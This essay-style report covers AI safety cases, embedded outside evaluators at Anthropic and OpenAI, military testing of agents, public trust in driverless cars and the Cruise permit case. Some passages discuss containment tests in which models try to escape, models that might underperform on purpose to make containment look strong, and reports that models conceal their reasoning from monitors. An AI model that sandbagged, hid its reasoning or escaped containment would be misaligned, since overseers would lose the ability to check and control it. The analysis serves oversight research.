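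OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

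The documents have to cover how the training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review that follows. Another team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training have to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training pauses automatically.

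The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's objection, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the same company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held at only one level of management. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that people need to look deeper than rules and laws, at the culture of the companies (quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

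OpenAI has since adopted part of the proposal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It also recommends training frontier models without live internet access. To test the containment, teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the internet or contact other agents they should be isolated from.

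If the models fail to escape, that is evidence of strong containment only to the extent that they tried. A model that underperformed on purpose would make the containment look stronger than it is, so the safety case needs a separate reason to believe that the models made a real effort.

Critics doubt that current evidence can support the broad claim that training a much more capable model is safe. thezvi calls OpenAI's list a good one, but thinks a company could do everything on it and still lack an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The National Academies judge that existing formal verification methods cannot scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

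Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI question whether they can reliably monitor their most advanced unreleased models. According to unnamed sources, some of these models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but they matter a great deal to any safety case that relies on reading a model's chain of thought.

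OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base these levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower.

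Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them. A company could therefore be the only one able to tell when its duty to prove anything had begun.

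### What an outside checker needs

An outside assessor needs access to the system and to the data and incident logs behind the company's claims. She also needs the freedom to publish what she finds, and independence from whoever pays her. An assessor of the hospital robot who saw only a demonstration would not learn the height of the scanner, and without the incident log she might not learn about the night when a wheel jolted for no apparent reason. If the maker could keep her findings secret, other hospitals would not benefit from them. If it could replace her with a more lenient assessor next year, she might not pursue the problems she found.

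AI companies made large promises about such access in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and said his company would do the same.

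Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. They differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the system | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, code and tools, depending on the assessment |
| Data, logs and staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Selected data and flagged behaviour; limits on interviews; no internal chat |
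| Freedom to publish | No prior approval, but Anthropic can request limited redactions | Terms differ; Apollo Research needs confirmation of what it learns from staff |
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the assessors, and in many cases approves each team member |

Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic and can publish findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the reason. Such a disclosure would at least tell readers what kind of evidence is missing.

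Only METR has these terms. Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and argues that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator required it to.

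Reviewers also need enough time, even when they have good access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They will have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests, and they will not get through everything. A small team can still examine a few important claims properly, but readers should not assume that it approves of whatever it doesn't mention.

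An earlier investigation at OpenAI supports Krell's point. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site studying the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

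ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of OpenAI's new assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo has the longest stated assignment, with six people for four months.

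Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

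Apollo's terms on publication are better than a simple veto for OpenAI. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access, which seems right given these terms.

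Apollo will assess four claims that together form a small safety case: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim relies heavily on the fourth. If models can hide their reasoning, a search of the internal records that finds no attempts is much weaker evidence that none took place, even if the records are accurate.

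Incident logs are especially important because a company may not know which incidents matter, or may prefer not to discuss them. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that allegation yet. An assessor with the full log could judge how serious the incidents were without relying on someone else's selection.

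The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September, commits the companies to independent outside assessment. It is voluntary, so a company does not break the law by giving its auditor little access. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord in announcing assessment arrangements with very different terms, which suggests it leaves each company a lot of freedom over access and publication.

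An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, can require a company to have an audit, which is better than relying on the company's promise to have one. But a legal duty to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor the incident logs or the right to publish. The company may also still choose and pay the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing such conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which can reduce the problem but not remove it.

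### When the tester, buyer and user are separate

Armed forces often divide these roles between organisations. A contractor builds the system, a procurement office buys it, a test organisation examines it and a military unit uses it. The tester earns nothing from a sale and does not have to meet the procurement office's deadline. In the United States, Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983, partly so that the people buying weapons would not be the only judges of whether they worked.

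*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps. Testing produces data, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to put the system into use, considering operational need, cost and schedule as well as the evaluation. This separation helps testers report bad news, but it does not oblige anyone to act on it. A commander who urgently needs the system may accept a risk that the tester would not. OpenAI, by contrast, builds the model, writes the safety case, holds the vetoes and uses the model in its own work.

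The United States launched a military system called Agent Network in June 2026, promising rigorous testing. It will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to examine what evidence could support such promises. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices, including that behaviour is repeatable and that old evidence still applies, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

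Testers can't predict how an agent will perform on a long task just by measuring its steps separately. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because each output becomes the next input, so an early mistake about the position of a convoy, for example, can distort everything that follows.

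An agent with a memory also changes as it works, so it may differ from the agent that passed the test a month earlier even if nobody has updated it. The test results can be accurate and the claim reasonable while the argument connecting them no longer holds. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weak link for agents.

The study concludes that the documented evidence cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. For example, "the agent gives commanders reliable advice" is too broad. A test organisation might support the narrower claim that, in one region and with six named data sources, the agent cannot send an order without a person's approval because a separate program blocks it. That claim does not cover whether the person will read the order carefully before approving it, and the study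 leaves human supervision for later research.

Richard and colleagues also recommend that evidence have an expiry condition and that a named person or body be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, a test result might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as someone connects the agent to a seventh source of data. The unit would then have to stop using the agent until the testers had examined it again, even if nothing had gone wrong.

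## Whether the public and institutions trust the result

Companies write safety cases and audit reports for regulators and large buyers. Most other people form an opinion of driverless cars without reading them, and many of those opinions are unfavourable. One explanation is that weak validation causes this distrust, but people may also object for reasons that no test could address.

### What people tell pollsters

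Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, when only 5 per cent had ridden in a driverless car. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) combined surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The national teams ran their surveys at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, so the average mixes answers from quite different stages of the technology. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary. YouGov also polled 1,002 American adults about driverless taxis, and polled 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority in June 2026.

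| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Bautista and colleagues, 29 countries | "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" | 57% chose 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| YouGov, Britain | Comfort riding in a self-driving car | 73% fairly or very uncomfortable |
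| YouGov, US | Trust in driverless taxis | 74% "not very much" or "not at all" |
| Greater London Authority, London | Use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London | 42% oppose, 29% support |

Asking people whether they would feel comfortable in a driverless car, or whether such cars should be allowed, does not measure trust. A passenger can feel uncomfortable in a car she believes is safe, and someone can oppose driverless taxis because his brother drives a cab. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* describes the 73 per cent as uneasy about allowing the cars on British roads, but its table shows that the question was about riding in one. In January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads". The largest group, presumably the opponents, made up 62 per cent. Apparently, some people who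 would be uneasy riding in a driverless car would not ban them.

Attitudes also depend on what the AI is used for. About half of the people in the 29 countries were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. Americans were more worried than average about driverless cars but close to the average on robotic surgery, so a general dislike of AI cannot explain both answers.

### Would better tests change the answers?

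Weak validation could cause this distrust only if people knew the tests were weak, cared about it, and became more trusting when the evidence improved.

Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports a survey by the insurer Allianz in which more than 70 per cent of respondents in the UK and mainland Europe called automated driving too new and untested. Of all the surveys, this one most directly supports the claim that inadequate testing causes distrust. But respondents may not have thought about testing before the pollster raised it, and the statement combines "untested" with "new".

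People also worry about things that engineers find hard to test. The most common concern among Londoners, named by 48 per cent, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies, followed by road danger (41 per cent) and technical failure (39 per cent). People can have these worries without knowing how the vehicles have been tested.

Public opinion shows little sign of improving as evidence of safety accumulates. Waymo's safety record is much longer than it was in 2023, but the share of Australians who did not trust or feel comfortable with self-driving cars rose from 22.2 per cent in 2023 to 34.4 per cent in 2026, according to a survey reported in techAU's *Australian sentiment drops Autonomous Vehicles as we wait for AV legislation* (2026). techAU blames news coverage, which reports failures and ignores uneventful trips. Australia has no driverless taxi service,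 so Waymo's record in Phoenix may also seem remote to people there.

The regulator's approval does not seem to have reassured many drivers in the Netherlands, the first country in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible. IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026) reports a survey of 1,038 Dutch drivers soon after the approval, in which 67 per cent believed self-driving cars were not currently safer than cars driven by people. That may be a reasonable view of a system that still needs a driver's constant attention.

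Better evidence could still increase trust, because most of these people have probably never seen it. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that AI experts, who have presumably seen more of it, are more optimistic than the public. In the US, 84 per cent of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of the public. However, this gap may exist partly because optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

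### Unfamiliarity, jobs and companies

Unfamiliarity could explain much of the unease. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. The sample included roughly 250 riders, so the 40 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

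Riders' greater comfort with driverless taxis doesn't show that riding creates trust, because riders choose to ride. About 7 per cent of all adults are comfortable with the taxis. Riders are 5 per cent of adults, made up of 2 per cent who are comfortable and 3 per cent who are less comfortable. Even if no ride changed anyone's mind, the gap would appear if about 30 per cent of comfortable people had taken a ride and only about 3 per cent of everyone else had. It seems plausible that enthusiasts are ten times as likely to try a driverless taxi. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone afterwards.

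Familiarity with an automated system may not be enough to make people trust it. In a survey by the law firm Kennedys, only 31 per cent of UK respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains, although London has run automatic trains since the 1960s. Either many people don't realise they have been riding on them, or the rides have not made them comfortable. The Victoria line keeps a member of staff in the cab, so respondents may have been imagining trains with no staff in the cab.

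More than 60 per cent of Britons also expect driverless vehicles to harm employment, according to Auto Express. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes a University of California San Diego analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults, probably collected in 2021. About 85 per cent expected driverless vehicles to lead to job losses, and 62 per cent said they would probably or definitely not want to ride in one. Behram Wali, who led the analysis, argues that people's willingness to accept the cars is directly tied to their fears about jobs and inequality.

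At least 23 per cent of the sample expected job losses without being unwilling to ride in a self-driving car, even if everyone who was unwilling also expected job losses. People with more education, higher incomes or more awareness of the technology were more willing to ride, but also more likely to think it would disrupt jobs and widen inequality. Fear for jobs may therefore do more to turn people against allowing the cars than against riding in one, and a better crash record would not address that fear.

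Distrust of companies is harder to measure. Only 17 per cent of Londoners trust the operators of autonomous vehicles a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people distrust the executives promoting AI as well as the technology. Researchers have paid less attention to this kind of distrust. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that even there, the papers concentrated on technical properties such as robustness and often neglected the institutions around a system.

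Differences in trust between countries are also hard to attribute to testing. In YouGov's study, 41 per cent of Poles and 44 per cent of Singaporeans were uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 73 per cent of Britons, although all of them could read the same crash statistics. Bautista and colleagues found that country differences accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes, so national rules on testing can explain very little of who is uneasy. A weakness in testing that affects every country could still lower trust everywhere, but comparing countries would not reveal it. Weak validation is therefore one of several possible causes of distrust, and only an experiment can show whether evidence changes anyone's mind.

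### Showing people a certificate or a proof

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had an AI adviser and was told nothing about its quality. A second was told that TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, had certified the AI. A third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

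The certificate and the proof made almost no difference to trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the plain AI, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. The kind of assurance accounted for 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers (η² = 0.003). The difference between the verified and the plain AI has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.34 to 0.10, so if the proof raised trust at all, it probably did so by no more than a tenth of a point. People did, however, feel that they understood the verified AI better.

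The effect on behaviour is less certain. People gave the verified adviser an average of €56,000 and the plain one €51,700, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough interval for the difference runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more for the verified adviser, so the effect could still be large enough to matter to a bank. The money was imaginary, and the researchers had told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. That warning may have removed most of the reason to be reassured.

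Half the participants then learned that the investment had gained 10 per cent a year over five imaginary years, and half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. The two groups' trust in the adviser differed by 1.25 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the group told of a gain would trust the adviser more than one from the other group about 81 per cent of the time. The text they read also gave the market as a reason for the result. One investment's result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, just as one successful run is weak evidence of a robot's, but it influenced participants' trust far more than a proof did.

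Part of the problem may be that people don't know what a certificate means. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that also found no effect of AI certification labels on trust, though some studies of security seals on shopping websites did find one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI systems. Some interviewees wanted a central body to issue the labels so that companies could not invent their own. There was also concern that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

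### Showing people an error rate

A plain error rate seems to work better than a certificate, at least when that rate is high. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans five transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five transcripts, and the researchers told only some participants how many.

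| AI's correct answers | Switched to the AI, number hidden | Switched, number shown | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 | +2 |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | About +10 | About +10 |

When people could not see the AI's accuracy rate, they relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best, and the worst one made them less accurate than they had been alone. Showing the rate significantly reduced reliance on the two weaker systems and prevented that loss of accuracy. It made no significant difference for the best AI, because its rate of 60 per cent was about what people had already expected.

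This experiment supports one part of the causal version, because people did adjust their behaviour to evidence. But they adjusted it only downwards, and for the causal version to hold, good evidence must also raise trust. Good evidence might raise trust in driverless cars, since most Dutch drivers think these cars are no safer than human drivers and would be surprised by a good result. The participants also had better information than any buyer gets. They knew exactly how often the AI was right on the five cases in front of them, whereas a real test result comes from other cases and may not apply to the buyer's own.

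Older experiments give mixed results on how much accuracy affects trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), trust depended more on a system's accuracy than on how faithfully its explanations described its workings. But *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that watching accuracy change had no significant effect on people's trust. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly raise trust in the model.

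Helping people judge an AI can also push their trust in the wrong direction. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people who were given support for calibrating their trust with people in an earlier experiment who had none. Average trust in the accuracy of an overconfident AI was lower with the support (4.42 compared with 5.22, η² = 0.205), as a designer would want. But trust in an underconfident AI, which is right more often than its stated confidence suggests, was also lower (4.42 compared with 4.99, η² = 0.100). Many people may have taken any warning about the AI's confidence as a reason to trust it less.

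### Trusting too much

Weak evidence can also raise trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even if this was only 50 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin when the two possible answers are equally common. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. A company that publishes a poor test result could therefore gain more trust than one that publishes nothing, particularly if it gives the result only as a percentage.

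*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration of overtrust in a robot. A robot led volunteers to a meeting room at the Georgia Institute of Technology, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then stood in the corridor and pointed to an exit the volunteer had never used, although the way they had come in was clearly marked.

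All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who would follow it after seeing that is about 75 to 100 per cent, so the result is strong despite the small sample. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by furniture. Two of the six people tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot, and only two left the way they had come in.

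The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and some may have guessed that the fire was not real or thought they should follow the robot. In a real fire they might have been more careful, or had even less time to think. The experiment still shows that people can ignore direct, recent evidence of failure when a machine looks as if somebody has put it in charge.

It is therefore hard to argue that weak validation generally causes distrust. Nobody had told the game-show participants the AI's error rate, so they relied on it even though it was usually wrong. The volunteers followed a robot that had failed the only test they had seen. These results fit the thesis much better if it is about whether trust is justified, because that version allows for too much trust as well as too little.

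Correcting an error when it happens may help more than warning people beforehand. Ding and colleagues logged 15 sessions with their trust-measuring chatbot, and estimated overtrust fell in all six cases where a correction occurred. This is only weak evidence, because there were few cases and no comparison group.

### Permits for a limited use

Unlike the public, regulators read test evidence, and they can do more than trust or distrust a system. When the evidence is thin, they usually permit limited use and collect more evidence. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. The Dutch approval requires a driver to supervise. According to Auto Express, London's transport authority granted licences in August 2026 that let Waymo and Uber, with its British partner Wayve, begin robotaxi services. Australia still keeps fully driverless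 cars off public roads while its governments work on a law.

A limited permit reduces the harm from a mistake and lets the company accumulate miles that nobody can collect beforehand. It also relies on the company to report what happens during those miles. The delivery robot's 1,000 clean crossings were consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, but if the operator reports only half of its failures, that limit doubles to about 6 in 1,000. A regulator that discovers one missing report therefore has to reconsider all the company's earlier evidence.

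### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 one California regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

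On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. Its staff played a video of the crash, which they planned to show without explanation. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging at the end, and the staff did not mention it. Cruise's statements to the press described the human driver's collision and the car's braking but left out the dragging.

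The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the complete video. On 26 October, the company stopped driverless operations across the country.

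In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the crash. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and it later admitted to filing a false one and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

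The DMV cited both the danger and the misrepresentation, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Disclosure seems to have mattered a great deal, because Cruise had a software remedy within weeks and still did not get its driverless service back. Waymo kept its permit to operate in California's cities despite recalls over school buses and flooded streets. The Cruise case supports the thesis about justification, but testing was only part of the problem. The regulator also needed to know what had happened in one crash, and Cruise had a recording of it but did not explain it.

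### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so its prices can be more informative than an opinion poll. Insurers can also use claims, which other drivers and injured people file whether or not the carmaker considers a crash important. Swiss Re's joint study with Waymo used such claims, so it is stronger evidence than Waymo's own crash reports, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

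Zurich's discount for Tesla owners in Australia has a weaker basis. According to techAU, the insurer charges drivers less if they use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and claims the system has one-seventh as many accidents as human drivers. The accident data come directly from Tesla. The comparison may also be unfair, because drivers choose when to switch the system on.

Suppose that the system and human drivers both have one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four on city streets. If 90 per cent of the system's kilometres are on motorways, it will average 1.3 crashes per million kilometres. If only 30 per cent of the human drivers' kilometres are on motorways, they will average 3.1. The system would look more than twice as safe, even though the two are equally safe on each type of road. Even a comparison that accounted for road type would not show how the system performs alone,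 because an attentive driver is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Zurich can offer a discount without resolving all this, because it can compare these customers' claims with those of others and change the price when policies renew. If it is wrong for a year, it loses some money. A discount is therefore evidence that an insurer considers the risk worth taking at that price, and perhaps that it wants Tesla owners as customers.

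When insurers cannot estimate a risk, they may exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude certain generative AI claims from general liability policies. An insurer may use these clauses only because there are too few past claims to set a price, even if it doesn't consider the technology dangerous. The thesis about justification predicts this effect of weak evidence.

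### Hospitals

When evidence is limited, some hospitals first pilot the software in a way that cannot affect patients, as Mass General Brigham did in its silent test of Epic's sepsis model. Such a pilot delays any benefit, but staff can discover a high rate of false alarms before they have to respond to them.

Many American hospitals use predictive models without checking how accurate they are on the hospital's own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Most of the hospitals using models got them from the supplier of their medical records software. These models are easy to switch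 on and may seem already approved.

The hospitals that did not check their models locally may have been using good ones. But hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside tests showed how many cases it missed, so professional buyers with access to the evidence can also trust a model too much. The hospitals' patients had no say in the purchase.
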